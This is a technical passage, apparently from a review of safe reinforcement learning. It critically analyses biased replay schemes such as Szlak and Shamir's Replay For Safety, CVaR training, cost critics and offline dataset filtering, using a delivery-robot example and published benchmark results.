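At $\beta = 1$, a transition that comes up five times as often as under uniform sampling gets a fifth of the weight. The product $P(i)\,w_i$ is then $1/N$ for every transition, so with a squared error the average update is the same as under uniform replay. The algorithm also divides all weights by the largest one, which only changes the step size. Schaul and colleagues start $\beta$ at 0.4 or 0.5 and raise it to 1 by the end of training. They argue that a small bias matters little early on, when the policy is still changing. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes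 the same correction, also raised to full strength during training.

The weights restore the proportions in the buffer, which may differ from those in the environment, as with the robot's twenty lucky shortcut runs.

Importance weights also undo bias that a designer has added on purpose. Suppose an engineer gives crashes five times their normal priority in a standard prioritised buffer and leaves the weights on. Early in training, the extra crashes lower the shortcut's value, and the robot may switch to the detour. As $\beta$ approaches 1, the weights cancel the effect of the extra crashes. If the robot still tries the shortcut occasionally, the shortcut's value rises back towards 8 and the robot returns to it. To keep the bias, the engineer has to leave the crash multiplier out of the probabilities used to compute the weights, and should check the crash rate after $\beta$ has reached its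 final value.

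## The Replay For Safety scheme and its tests

Prioritised replay unintentionally biases the outcomes it samples. Szlak and Shamir's *Replay For Safety* introduces a bias deliberately, sampling the lowest rewards more often for actions whose immediate rewards vary a lot.

### How the scheme chooses what to replay

The agent explores for a fixed number of steps to fill its buffer, and from then on it replays with probability $v$ at each step. A replay draws the stored transition $(s,a,r,s')$ with probability

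$$w(s,a,s',r) = \frac{\mathrm{var}(s,a)}{\sum_{\bar s,\bar a}\mathrm{var}(\bar s,\bar a)} \cdot \frac{e^{-\beta r}}{\sum_{r'}e^{-\beta r'}} \cdot \frac{1}{n(s,a,r)}$$

Here $\mathrm{var}(s,a)$ is the variance of the immediate rewards the agent has received for action $a$ in state $s$. The sum is over the distinct rewards $r'$ seen for that pair, and $n(s,a,r)$ is the number of distinct next states seen with reward $r$.

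The variance factor determines how replays are divided among state-action pairs. For an action that crashes with a small probability $p$, the variance is roughly proportional to $p$, so an action that crashes ten times as often gets about ten times as many replays. This difference is useful because replaying crashes in equal shares on both routes could never move the delivery robot off the shortcut. But variance peaks at $p = 0.5$ and then falls, so an action that crashes nine times in ten gets no more replays than one that crashes once in ten.

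The exponential factor determines how likely the agent is to see each outcome again. The effect of a given $\beta$ depends on the units of reward, as with the parameter of exponential utility. At $\beta = 5$, an outcome with a reward one point lower is about 148 times as likely to be replayed. With the delivery robot's rewards of 10 and −10, practically every replayed shortcut run is a crash. If the designer rescaled those rewards to 0.01 and −0.01, a crash would be only 1.1 times as likely to be replayed as a success.

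Both remaining sums count each distinct value once, regardless of how often it has occurred, so one crash in the buffer is enough to fill nearly all of that route's replays. If the lowest reward came with a scratched robot 99 times and a wrecked robot once, half the replays with that reward would show the wreck.

### What the theorems cover

The Q-table converges with probability 1 if the learning rates meet the usual conditions, the agent keeps trying every action in the states it keeps visiting, and the replay weights converge (Theorem 1). The weights above converge because the measured variances approach the true ones and every possible reward eventually occurs.

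Theorem 2 is the safety result. "Safe" in this theorem means preferring an action whose immediate reward varies less. The theorem doesn't mention a cost, a limit or a probability of harm. It considers a single pair $(s,a)$ that holds nearly all the reward variance in the whole problem, so that nearly all replays go to this pair and show its lowest reward, $r_{\min}$. Suppose $a$ is the best action in $s$ without replay, and $b$ is another action there. The agent comes to prefer $b$ if $a$'s original advantage over $b$ is smaller than

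$$v\,(R - r_{\min}) \;+\; \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,\big[V_0(s') - V(s')\big] \;+\; v\gamma\Big[\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,V(s') - \bar V_{\min}\Big]$$

where $R$ is the mean reward, $V_0$ and $V$ are the best values of a state without and with replay, and $\bar V_{\min}$ is the average of $V$ over the states that can follow the lowest reward. The first term is the direct effect of replaying bad rewards. The second carries back any fall in later values, and the third compares the usual next states with those that follow the worst reward.

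The delivery robot comes close to meeting the theorem's condition, since the shortcut accounts for 93% of the variance. Its task lasts one step, so only the first term matters. The robot switches to the detour if $2.16 < 18v$, which means $v > 0.12$, the same threshold found earlier for the replay share.

Staying with $a$ can be dangerous even if no alternative $b$ passes the test. Szlak and Shamir interpret this result as showing that it isn't, because the variance must have come from relatively good outcomes. But if the shortcut's reward is 100, its advantage over the detour is 83.16, and under the theorem, the robot switches only when $v$ exceeds 0.84. At $v = 0.5$ the robot stays on the shortcut and crashes on one delivery in ten, because the reward for successful deliveries is so high.

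### The missing visit frequency

Szlak and Shamir's formula for the replay share leaves out the visit frequency $\mu(s,a)$ because of an error at one point in the proof of Theorem 1. The proof should use the probability that a real step visits $(s,a)$, but it uses the sum of the probabilities $q(s',r|s,a)$ of each next state and reward. That sum is always 1, because these probabilities are conditional on the agent being in $s$ and taking $a$.

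The resulting error can be large. Suppose ten pairs share the variance equally, so each gets a tenth of all replays. Each pair gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.6 and −100 with probability 0.4, for a mean of 20. With $v = 0.5$, the printed formula gives a replay share of 0.09 and a learned mean reward of about 9. But if the agent spreads its real steps evenly over 80 pairs, as many as in a grid of 20 cells with four moves, then $\mu = 1/80$, the replay share is 0.89, and the learned mean is about −87.

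The replay share can exceed $v$, although the printed formula caps it there. A designer who sets $v = 0.5$ therefore cannot assume that real experience will supply at least half of every estimate. Even if a pair receives only one replay in 10,000, its value is still learned mostly from replays if the agent tries it on fewer than one real step in 10,000. The value then drifts towards the pair's worst recorded outcome, however rare that outcome is. An emergency manoeuvre that the agent seldom needs could therefore look disastrous. García and Fernández object to risk-sensitive methods that alter action values partly because these methods lose the true long-term value of each action, and the same objection applies here.

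Correcting the formula doesn't overturn Theorem 2's main conclusion. The volatile pair's true replay share is at least $v$, so in a one-step task its value falls by at least the amount given in the theorem. The problem is the theorem's assumption that replay doesn't affect the other actions because their weights are tiny. A tiny weight is harmless only if it is also small compared with the action's visit frequency. Szlak and Shamir call their exploration condition "greedy in the limit", and an agent that fits that name tries its rejected actions less and less often, so even a tiny weight eventually dominates.

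The delivery robot can therefore get stuck on either route, as it did earlier under simpler replay weights. With $v = 0.5$ and $\beta = 5$, a robot that tries both routes equally often learns values of about −3.7 for the shortcut and 4.0 for the detour. It moves to the detour and stays there, as intended. But if an early crash on the detour has pushed that route's entry well below zero, and the robot takes the shortcut on 95% of its real deliveries, the entries settle at −0.9 for the shortcut and −3.2 for the detour, so the robot keeps preferring the shortcut. Detour crashes make up only 7% of all replays, but the robot tries the detour so seldom that they supply more than half of the updates to the detour's entry.

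### The two grid tests

Szlak and Shamir tested the scheme in two small grid worlds where the agent moves up, down, left or right. In both they set $v = 0.5$ and $\beta = 5$, trained for 50,000 episodes from random starting cells, and used a learning rate of $1/t^{0.6}$.

One test uses a grid of 4 by 5 cells. Some moves are volatile, giving a reward of 100 with probability 0.6 and −100 with probability 0.4. Reaching the goal gives 150 and ends the episode, and every other move gives −1. Every move goes where the agent intends, so only the rewards are random. Ordinary Q-learning went straight to the goal across the volatile moves. With biased replay, the agent took a slightly longer route around them.

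Szlak and Shamir describe the direct route as having the highest expected return, but whether it does depends on the discount factor, which they don't report. A volatile move gives an average reward of 20, so an agent can also accumulate reward by going back and forth across it. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a reward of $-1$ for the move back, this loop has an expected return of about 955, far more than reaching the goal. The direct route can be best only if the discount factor is much lower.

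The other test is a version of the textbook cliff-walking problem on a 4 by 6 grid. The start and the goal are at opposite ends of one edge, with four cliff cells between them. The reward is −1 for each move, −12 for a fall and +10 for reaching the goal. One move in ten goes in a random direction, except that moves into the goal always succeed. The Q-learning agent walked along the cliff, while the agent with biased replay kept farther away.

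A slight bias against falling was enough to move the agent away from the cliff edge, because a safer route is worth almost as much. If a failed move is equally likely to go in each of the four directions, a fall ends the run, and there is no discounting, the edge route is worth about 3.1 points from the cell beside the start, and a route one column farther from the cliff is worth 3.0. These values count only the slips that end in a fall.

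The cliff grid also shows that variance does not distinguish harmful accidents from lucky ones. An agent walking along the edge has a 0.025 probability of slipping over the cliff, which gives a reward 11 points lower than an ordinary step. In the cell beside the goal, an agent that tries to move away has the same probability of slipping into the goal, which gives a reward 11 points higher. The two variances are equal, so the scheme replays both state-action pairs equally often.

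Szlak and Shamir present the experiments as support for Theorem 2, but the cliff grid isn't close to the case the theorem covers. Under the same assumptions about slips, no state-action pair there holds more than 9% of the total variance. The scheme's success is therefore weak evidence that it works outside that case. The published results are arrows on a map, showing the best action in each cell. The paper doesn't report falls per episode, average returns, the exploration rate or the number of training runs. It also doesn't vary $v$ or $\beta$, set a limit for the agent to meet, or try anything larger than 24 cells.

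### Comparisons with two older methods

Mihatsch and Neuneier's 2002 method also leaves the objective unchanged, but it changes the size of each learning step instead of the choice of data. The agent multiplies the error by $1-\kappa$ when an outcome is better than the current estimate and by $1+\kappa$ when it is worse. A $\kappa$ of zero gives ordinary Q-learning, and as $\kappa$ approaches 1 the agent optimizes only for the worst case.

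For the delivery robot, the two entries settle at

$$\text{shortcut: } \frac{8-10\kappa}{1-0.8\kappa} \qquad\qquad \text{detour: } \frac{5.84-6.04\kappa}{1-0.98\kappa}$$

which are equal at $\kappa = 0.435$. Above that, the robot takes the detour. At this point a crash counts $1.435/0.565 = 2.54$ times as much as a success. The same multiple came up earlier for a robot that oversamples every stored crash, because in a one-step task each crash is a negative error and each success a positive one. As with replay, the value needed depends on the customer's payment, and rises to 0.986 if the shortcut pays 100.

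Economists call the quantity that this rule learns an expectile. *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (2025) proves that learning from one-sided errors converges to it, and *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* (2026) proves convergence for a fixed policy's values when the expectile is applied at every step of a longer task. Mihatsch and Neuneier's idea has therefore gained some theoretical support since 2021. Szlak and Shamir argue for replay because it can treat state-action pairs differently, whereas a single $\kappa$ applies to all of them.

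The other comparison is with work by Chris Gaskett from 2003. García and Fernández give the update that Gaskett proposed, called β-pessimistic Q-learning, whose target is

$$r + \gamma\Big[(1-\beta)\max_b Q(s',b) + \beta \min_b Q(s',b)\Big]$$

This $\beta$ is a weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to the $\beta$ in the replay formula. *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains* (Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues, 2019) uses a comparable update and explains it in terms of an attacker who, with some probability, takes control in the next state and picks the worst action there. The update is therefore pessimistic about what the agent might be made to do next, while the reward $r$ is averaged as usual.

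| Method | Grid with volatile rewards | Cliff grid |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Direct, volatile route | Along the edge |
| Biased replay | Around the volatile moves | Away from the edge |
| Mihatsch and Neuneier | Safe route | No safe route at any $\kappa$ tried |
| Gaskett | Same route as Q-learning | Safe route |

Szlak and Shamir tested Mihatsch and Neuneier's method on the cliff with 500,000 episodes and values of $\kappa$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Every resulting agent either walked along the edge or jumped off at once to end the episode. Szlak and Shamir suspect that the right balance is hard to find because the errors in the cliff grid form one broad hump instead of a few separate peaks.

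This failure is odd, however, because a moderate setting should have worked. On the same rough count as before, a $\kappa$ of 0.4 lowers the edge route to about 1.0 and leaves the other at 3.0. The result may depend on details the paper leaves out, such as the discount factor or what happens after a fall.

Szlak and Shamir explain the failure of Gaskett's method by saying that no algorithm with a worst-case objective can find the safe route in the volatile grid, because all moves there are deterministic and the policy alone fixes the path. But under Heger's Q̂-learning, a single −100 would permanently lower the value of a volatile move. β-pessimistic learning can also differ from Q-learning when moves are deterministic. Suppose one move leads to a state whose two actions are worth 10 and −100, and another leads to a state whose only action is worth 8. Q-learning picks the first move. At $\beta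 = 0.1$, Gaskett's rule values the first state at −1 and picks the second move. Szlak and Shamir don't say which of Gaskett's updates they ran or with what weight. These details matter because García and Fernández report that in Gaskett's own cliff experiments, the rule at $\beta = 0.5$ was as pessimistic as Q̂-learning, though it sometimes reached the goal.

### Against each definition of safety

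The scheme doesn't enforce safety under any of the definitions given earlier. The counterexamples below use $v = 0.5$ and $\beta = 5$ where specific values matter.

| Requirement | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Crash probability, or expected crashes, at most 0.05 | The shortcut pays 100. A robot that takes it on 95% of deliveries learns 38 for it and 5 for the detour, so it stays and crashes at a rate of 0.10. |
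| No crash in any run | The robot can stay in its depot for a reward of 0, but it learns nearly 5 for the detour, which crashes once in a hundred deliveries. |
| At most one walkway step in nearly every run | Each walkway step costs the same, so its reward has no variance and the scheme never replays it. |
| Low variance of the total return | The crash shows up one step after the choice of route. |
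| Good worst case, or high CVaR | The outcome with the lower immediate reward has the better future. |
| Safety during training | The agent has to keep trying every action, including the dangerous ones. |

A small change to the delivery robot example gives the case of the delayed crash. Suppose choosing a route earns zero reward, and the reward for the outcome arrives one step later. A robot that got through then always receives its reward, and a robot that crashed always loses 10. The risk is the same as before, but every state-action pair now has a fixed reward, so all the variances are zero. The formula for the weights becomes 0/0, and the agent has nothing to replay. Without discounting, it goes back to the shortcut. The cliff grid avoids this problem because the penalty for a fall comes on the move that causes it.

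The scheme can even make an agent more reckless. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes. One gives a reward of 5 and leads to a state worth −50, and the other gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state worth 50. Without discounting, the action is worth 3 on average, so the agent should prefer a certain 10. But the scheme ranks outcomes only by immediate reward, and at $\beta = 5$ it almost always replays the better outcome, because that one has the lower reward. If replays make up half of the action's updates, its learned value is 27, and the agent chooses it over the certain 10. This doesn't contradict Theorem 2, because the theorem's third term is negative here. A designer could avoid this case by ranking outcomes by $r + \gamma V(s')$ instead of $r$, but the weights would then change with the values they help determine, and the convergence proof doesn't cover that.

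### Follow-up work

Nobody seems to have replicated the grid tests or built directly on the scheme by late 2026, although a small study would be easy to miss. The closest recent work, *Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay* (Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof, 2026), treats outcome bias as a fault to remove. It still uses prioritised replay to choose which state-action pair to revisit, but then draws uniformly from that pair's stored outcomes, so each outcome is sampled in proportion to how often it appears in the buffer for that pair. It doesn't cite *Replay For Safety*.

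The Replay For Safety experiments suggest that replaying rare bad outcomes too often can make a neural network perform worse. Agents trained on five small Atari-style games with altered rewards. Each positive reward had a 2% chance of dropping by 30 points and otherwise rose by about 0.61, which left the average the same. The agents were then scored on the unchanged games. In Freeway, the average score over training was 49.1 with uniform replay, 1.8 with prioritised replay and 38.6 with the proposed correction. In Space Invaders, the scores were 73.9, 19.6 and 75.6. There was no such drop in Breakout.

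A slippery grid with a reward of 100 at the goal and −300 for falling into a hole is more like the cliff task. Late in training, agents with uniform replay reached the goal in 86% of test runs, against 62% with prioritised replay and 87% with the correction. These figures measure successes, not falls, and prioritised replay favours surprising outcomes, whether good or bad. Still, Szlak and Shamir's rule favours rare bad rewards much more strongly, and its effect on a neural network seems untested.

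*Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs* (2023) also reaches the cautious cliff route, but by training Q-learning on an estimate of the worst plausible transition probabilities, using only samples from the ordinary environment. The paper also calculates the exact robust solution for its cliff world, which the learned policy closely resembles. Szlak and Shamir had no such solution to compare with, because their scheme doesn't start from a stated level of risk.

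Engineers who oversample accidents now often do so to train a separate risk predictor rather than the agent's reward estimates. *Biased-Attention Guided Risk Prediction for Safe Decision-Making at Unsignalized Intersections* (2025) draws half of each training batch from episodes that ended in a collision. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) keeps a permanent store of unsafe transitions, so the predictor still trains on failures after the policy has mostly stopped causing them, and uses the prediction to filter actions. *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) trains the driving policy itself on replay biased towards near misses and human takeovers, but a risk monitor still checks each action while the car is driving.

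## Sampling bad outcomes more often in larger systems

Szlak and Shamir's scheme relies on biased sampling alone to make an agent cautious. Researchers who train neural networks also sample bad outcomes more often, but they usually combine the sampling with a component that defines the safety requirement, such as a stated measure of risk, a Lagrange multiplier, an action filter or a cost budget. The sampling supplies that component with data.

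### Training on the worst episodes

*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) trains a policy in simulation that is meant to work on a real robot whose exact mass and friction are unknown. In each iteration, the algorithm draws 240 simulated robots with different physical parameters and runs the current policy once on each. To maximise CVaR across the simulated robots, it then updates the policy using only the runs with the lowest returns, for example the worst tenth.

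They tested the method on a one-legged hopping robot:

| Share of runs kept | Mean return | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,224 | 1,354 | 1,198 |
| Worst half | 3,122 | 1,196 | 984 |
| Worst fifth | 3,097 | 1,833 | 1,527 |
| Worst tenth | 3,063 | 2,848 | 1,618 |
| Worst twentieth | 2,889 | 2,633 | 1,662 |
| All, but only one simulated robot | 1,710 | 414 | 352 |

Training on the worst tenth lowered the mean return by 5% and more than doubled the 10th percentile. Keeping only the worst twentieth did slightly worse on both measures, perhaps because each update used just 12 runs. Most of the gain in mean return came from varying the robots at all. The policy also worked across a broad range of body masses when every robot in training had the same mass, though less well than when the mass varied.

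The algorithm only approximates its stated objective, which ranks simulated robots by their average return. With one run per robot, it can't distinguish a badly suited robot from an unlucky run.

### How discarding good episodes can stop learning

An agent that learns only from the worst 1% of episodes uses 4 out of a batch of 400. Besides wasting data, this can hide progress. The usual methods here are policy gradients, which adjust the action probabilities directly instead of keeping a table of values. For CVaR, the standard update is proportional to

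$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i\,:\,G_i\le \hat q} w_i\,(G_i-\hat q)\,\nabla\log \Pr(\text{actions in episode } i)$$

where $N$ is the batch size, $G_i$ is the return of episode $i$, and $\hat q$ is the highest return within the worst fraction $\alpha$. The weight $w_i$ is 1 unless the designer has altered the sampling. Since $G_i-\hat q$ is never positive, the update makes the actions in the selected episodes less likely, in proportion to how far each episode falls below $\hat q$.

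Suppose the delivery robot takes the shortcut on 90% of deliveries and trains with $\alpha = 0.05$. It crashes on 9.1% of deliveries, so the worst twentieth of a large batch consists entirely of crashes. They all return −10, so $\hat q$ is also −10, every term in the sum is zero, and the policy doesn't change. Always taking the detour has the highest CVaR at this $\alpha$. The robot already takes the detour on one delivery in ten, almost always successfully, but the update uses only the worst twentieth of the batch, which includes none of those successes. Except by chance in small batches, the policy doesn't change whenever the robot takes the shortcut on more than 4/9 of deliveries.

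With $\alpha = 0.2$, the update is no longer zero, but it points the wrong way. Crashes and successful detours together make up only 19% of deliveries, so the worst fifth also includes some successful shortcuts, and $\hat q$ is 10. A successful detour returns 6, a shortfall of 4. The average shortfall is 4.16 on the detour and 2 on the shortcut, so the robot stops taking the detour. It ends with a CVaR of 0 when 5.2 was possible.

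Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, call the zero-update problem "blindness to success". They proved that if a fraction $\beta > \alpha$ of episodes share the lowest return, the chance of escaping within $n$ updates is at most

$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, $\beta = 0.25$ and batches of 400, the bound is below one in ten million even after a million updates. Larger batches make it smaller because a lucky batch becomes less likely.

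The main example is a maze in which the agent gains 16 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per step, for up to 32 steps. The short route crosses a zone where, in a fifth of episodes, a guard takes an average of 32 points. The long route avoids the zone and has the higher CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$. At times during training, an agent using the standard update took the long route in as many as half of its episodes, but none of those episodes were among the worst 5%. In most batches, the worst episodes were all ones in which the agent wandered until the step limit, for a return of −32.

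### The cross-entropy sampler

Rajeswaran and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping every episode for the first 100 of 200 iterations. Greenberg and colleagues gradually lower the fraction of episodes they keep, from 1 to $\alpha$ over the first 80% of training. But an agent that learns from all its episodes early on tends to settle on the short route, which has the higher average return. Greenberg and colleagues therefore add a sampler that makes difficult conditions more common from the start.

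The sampler controls some feature of the simulation, such as how often the guard appears. It draws 80% of each batch from an altered distribution of conditions and 20% from the original one. The original episodes are used to determine which returns count as bad. The sampler then refits its distribution to the conditions that produced bad returns. This is called the cross-entropy method. Different conditions may become dangerous as the policy changes, and the original episodes help the sampler detect them.

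In the maze, the agent learned the long route only when training used both the sampler and the gradual schedule. It chose the short route without the sampler, and without the schedule it ignored successful episodes as much as the standard method did.

Greenberg and colleagues also trained a simulated car to follow an erratic driver who brakes hard at 0.2% of decision points. With $\alpha = 0.01$, their method reduced the average cost of the worst episodes by 28% compared with the baselines and avoided the rare accidents that an ordinary agent had. The standard CVaR method did worse than the ordinary agent even when measured by CVaR. In a third task, the standard method kept eight servers running at all times, while Greenberg and colleagues' method kept five and added more when demand peaked.

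### When the weights recover CVaR

To undo the altered sampling, each episode has a weight equal to the original probability of its conditions divided by their probability under the sampler. Suppose a simulator can place the obstacle that causes crashes on the shortcut, and the sampler raises its frequency from 0.10 to 0.50. Blocked runs get a weight of $0.10/0.50 = 0.2$ and clear runs a weight of $0.90/0.50 = 1.8$. In 100 shortcut runs, the weighted average return is

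$$\frac{50\times 0.2\times(-10) + 50\times 1.8\times 10}{100} = 8$$

which is the true average. The same weights give the true CVaR of 0 at $\alpha = 0.2$, based on 50 crashes instead of 10.

The weights recover CVaR exactly, apart from random error, if the sampler gives nonzero probability to every condition that can lead to a bad episode, $\hat q$ is the true threshold for the original environment, and the weights have no upper or lower limit. Greenberg and colleagues limit them to between 1/5 and 5 to keep training stable. If the sampler raised the obstacle's frequency to 0.80, a blocked run should have a weight of 0.125, but the lower limit would raise it to 0.2. Crashes would then count 1.6 times as much as they should, and the estimated CVaR would be −6 instead of 0.

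If the sampler drew episodes exactly from the worst fraction $\alpha$, every weight would equal $\alpha$ and the plain average of the sampled returns would be the CVaR, as in its dual form. Greenberg and colleagues proved that this sampling would also cut the variance of the update to at most $\alpha$ times its usual value. A designer who oversamples crashes, leaves out the weights and also trains on the worst fraction counts the same risk twice. For example, if half of the shortcut runs are blocked, the worst fifth are all crashes, and the shortcut scores −10 instead of 0.

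Whatever safety these agents have comes from the CVaR objective and the choice of $\alpha$, neither of which sets a limit on harm.

### Replay that improves the estimate of harm

Constrained methods usually use a cost critic, a network that estimates future cost. When harm is rare, the critic has few examples of it to learn from. A uniform batch of 256 detour runs contains 2.6 crashes on average, and about one batch in thirteen contains none. If the designer fills half of each batch with crashes and weights them by 0.02 and the other runs by 1.98, the average estimate of the crash probability is still 0.01, but its standard deviation from batch to batch falls from 0.0062 to 0.0006.

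Without the weights, the critic would learn a crash probability of 0.50. Even if replay made crashes on both routes look only five times as common as they are, the operator's limit of 0.05 would act like a limit of 0.01. The robot would then always take the detour and earn 5.84 instead of 6.80. Its crash rate would fall, so the designer might mistake the error for an improvement.

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used prioritised replay, which favours surprising transitions, with a cost critic for a simulated car. The cost combines the probability of a collision with the severity of the injuries. It is close to zero at most steps, with occasional spikes. Each transition has a reward error $\delta_r$ and a cost error $\delta_c$, and its priority is

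$$p = \frac{e}{1+e}\,|\delta_r| + \frac{1}{1+e}\,|\delta_c|, \qquad e = \frac{\delta_r}{\delta_c}\ \text{limited to between 0.2 and 5}$$

The sampling priority gives more weight to the larger of the reward and cost errors. With errors of 1 and 4, the priority is 3.4 whichever of the two is the cost error, so the rule doesn't prioritise safety over reward. Importance weights remove the sampling bias by the end of training, and a Lagrange multiplier imposes the limit on expected cost.

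Li and Okhrin then trained the same agent with and without prioritised replay and tested it in 75 recorded traffic scenes. The table gives the average risk to other road users:

| Whose risk the cost counts | Cost limit | With prioritised replay | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 0.6 | 0.071 | 0.165 |
| Everyone's | 0.75 | 0.088 | 0.139 |
| Everyone's | 1.0 | 0.099 | 0.134 |
| Only the car's own | 0.6 | 0.099 | 0.154 |
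| Only the car's own | 0.75 | 0.157 | 0.128 |
| Only the car's own | 1.0 | 0.119 | 0.176 |

Replay reduced the risk in five of the six comparisons, although the standard deviations are nearly as large as the averages. Replay wasn't enough on its own, since an agent with the same replay and multiplier but no memory of earlier observations had a risk of 0.213 at the strictest limit when the cost counted everyone's risk. In this experiment, better sampling seems to have helped the agent learn which actions had high costs, which the multiplier could then penalize.

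In *Dynamic Residual Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Safety-Critical Scenarios Decision-Making*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) replayed transitions with probability proportional to a risk score. The score depends on the time left before a collision, the time between a vehicle and a pedestrian passing the same point, and events such as emergency braking. It has a minimum value, so routine driving stays in the training data.

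In four dangerous scenarios, their cars collided in 0%, 1%, 1% and 4% of tests, compared with 31.5%, 6%, 7% and 97.5% for cars trained with ordinary PPO. But the method also changes how the car acts. A second policy, trained for safety, outputs its own action, and the car carries out a blend of the two policies' actions. When the risk score is high, the safety policy gets more than half of the weight, but never all of it. The framework also bars some actions outright, such as accelerating when a collision is close. No experiment removes the replay rule alone, so its share of the improvement is unknown. No component keeps the collision rate below a limit that an operator could choose.

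In *Safe Obstacle-Free Guidance of Space Manipulators in Debris Removal Missions*, Lam and Chhabra (2025) train a simulated robot arm to capture space debris. They similarly use prioritised replay to speed up learning and a separate critic to handle collisions.

### Separate buffers for safe and unsafe experience

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* trains networks to predict whether a four-legged robot will fall soon. Each training batch draws 20% of its samples from a buffer of safe transitions and 80% from a buffer of unsafe ones. An action filter uses the prediction to restrict the robot's behaviour; the sampling does not restrict it directly.

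Keeping the ratio fixed changes what the prediction means. Let $u$ be the natural share of unsafe samples and $s$ their share in training. For an ideal classifier with no other reweighting,

$$\text{learned odds of a fall} = \text{true odds} \times \frac{s/(1-s)}{u/(1-u)}$$

If 5% of states naturally lead to a fall, training with 80% unsafe samples multiplies the predicted odds of a fall by 76. A state with a true risk of 2% then gets a prediction of about 61%. A designer who wants the filter to act at a 10% risk, for example, must first divide the learned odds by 76. That correction is right only while $u$ stays at 5%, but $u$ decreases as the robot improves.

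The robot stayed upright more often than two baselines under pushes and on uneven ground. On flat ground, its predictor detected falls 30 steps ahead on average and missed 8% of unsafe episodes, compared with 12 steps and 17% for an earlier predictor called SafeFall. The two predictors differ in their labels and number of networks, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the buffers. In the main ablation, which varied how far ahead the predictor looks, 25 steps (half a second) worked better than 50. The ablation doesn't show whether 20% is a good ratio.

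### Filtering a fixed dataset

An agent that learns offline can't collect more crashes, so the choice of data matters even more. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) built the standard benchmark, DSRL, from more than 75,000 trajectories in 38 simulated tasks (*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*). They collected the data by training policies under many cost limits, so that each dataset contains both cautious and reckless behaviour. A learned policy counts as safe if its average total cost per episode doesn't exceed the limit. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the usual protocol as testing each method at three cost limits with three random seeds.

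That average can hide serious failures. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) trains policies using information about which states are safe, but cautions that its benchmark results measure average cost, not safety in every state. It tests each trained policy for 20 episodes. The erratic warehouse policy, which spends one run in a hundred entirely in the walkway, would have an 82% chance of showing no cost in that test.

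The simplest method, called BC-Safe, deletes every trajectory that went over the budget and trains a network to imitate the rest. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, tested it on 15 DSRL tasks alongside a filter that needs far fewer labels. Their filter learns a safety score from comparisons of short clips, averages the score over each trajectory and keeps the trajectories that score highest. The table shows reward and cost on four of the tasks:

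| Task and cost budget | Imitate everything | BC-Safe | Haroon and Fleming's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 20 | 2,876, cost 175 | 2,871, cost 6 | 2,499, cost 1 |
| PointGoal1, 25 | 17.5, cost 37 | 10.4, cost 13 | 7.2, cost 9 |
| PointButton2, 25 | 11.7, cost 67 | 6.0, cost 33 | 4.4, cost 28 |
| Swimmer, 20 | 120, cost 92 | 119, cost 37 | 116, cost 59 |

Both filters kept the average cost within budget on 12 of the 15 tasks. BC-Safe lost almost no reward on Ant, but it lost 40% on PointGoal1. It also left half of the PointGoal1 budget unused, because imitating trajectories that stayed within a budget doesn't teach the agent to use all of it.

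Haroon and Fleming also offer a statistical guarantee. They check 200 randomly chosen trajectories against the budget and pick a threshold for the score. With their settings, the procedure has at most a 10% chance of certifying a selection in which more than a quarter of the trajectories are over budget. If no threshold passes, it returns a selection marked as uncertified, which happened on 11 of the 15 tasks. The guarantee covers only the training data, not the policy's cost, which they measure afterwards.

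### Why whole trajectories work better than single steps

A designer could keep all the data and give more weight to safer actions. Haroon and Fleming tried this on nine tasks, multiplying each transition's influence by an exponential function of how much safer it was than average. Even with the exact costs, the resulting policies reached a cost of 235 on HalfCheetah and 169 on Ant, against a budget of 20. Filtering short segments kept costs within budget on only 2 of 15 tasks.

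They explain that avoiding a hazard takes a sequence of actions, and weighting the steps separately breaks up that sequence. Suppose two drivers record a dataset, passing through the same states equally often. The careful driver incurs no cost, and the reckless one incurs 0.5 at each of 100 steps. If each step's weight is $e^{-\text{cost}}$, reckless steps still make up 38% of the weighted data, and a network that imitates this mixture has a total cost of about 19. Filtering by total cost removes the reckless driver. Steeper weights would help in this example, and some of the step-by-step versions stayed within budget on PointGoal1, but none did on two harder navigation tasks.

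Other methods generate actions to match a requested outcome. The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), for example, is a sequence model that takes a desired reward and cost as input. Haroon and Fleming found that it went over budget on eight tasks even when they asked for a fifth of the allowed cost. It stayed within budget after retraining on a certified selection of training data. The choice of data therefore had more effect than the cost target.

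*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* steers imitation towards better examples by giving more weight to whole trajectories that combine high return with low cost. It also adds a penalty that adjusts during training to control expected cost.

### What the agent can't learn from safe data

Deleting bad outcomes can also remove the evidence that an action is dangerous. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of shortcut and detour deliveries, and the designer deletes every crash. Neither route then appears risky. Q-learning on the remaining data values the shortcut at 10 and the detour at 6, so the robot takes the shortcut every time.

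Imitation does little better, because the filter removes only 10% of the shortcuts and 1% of the detours, which leaves shortcuts as 47.6% of the data. A robot that imitates this mixture crashes with probability 0.053, compared with 0.055 before filtering. The filtered data contain no crashes, so they would pass any test of their contents, but the policy trained on them still exceeds the operator's limit of 0.05.

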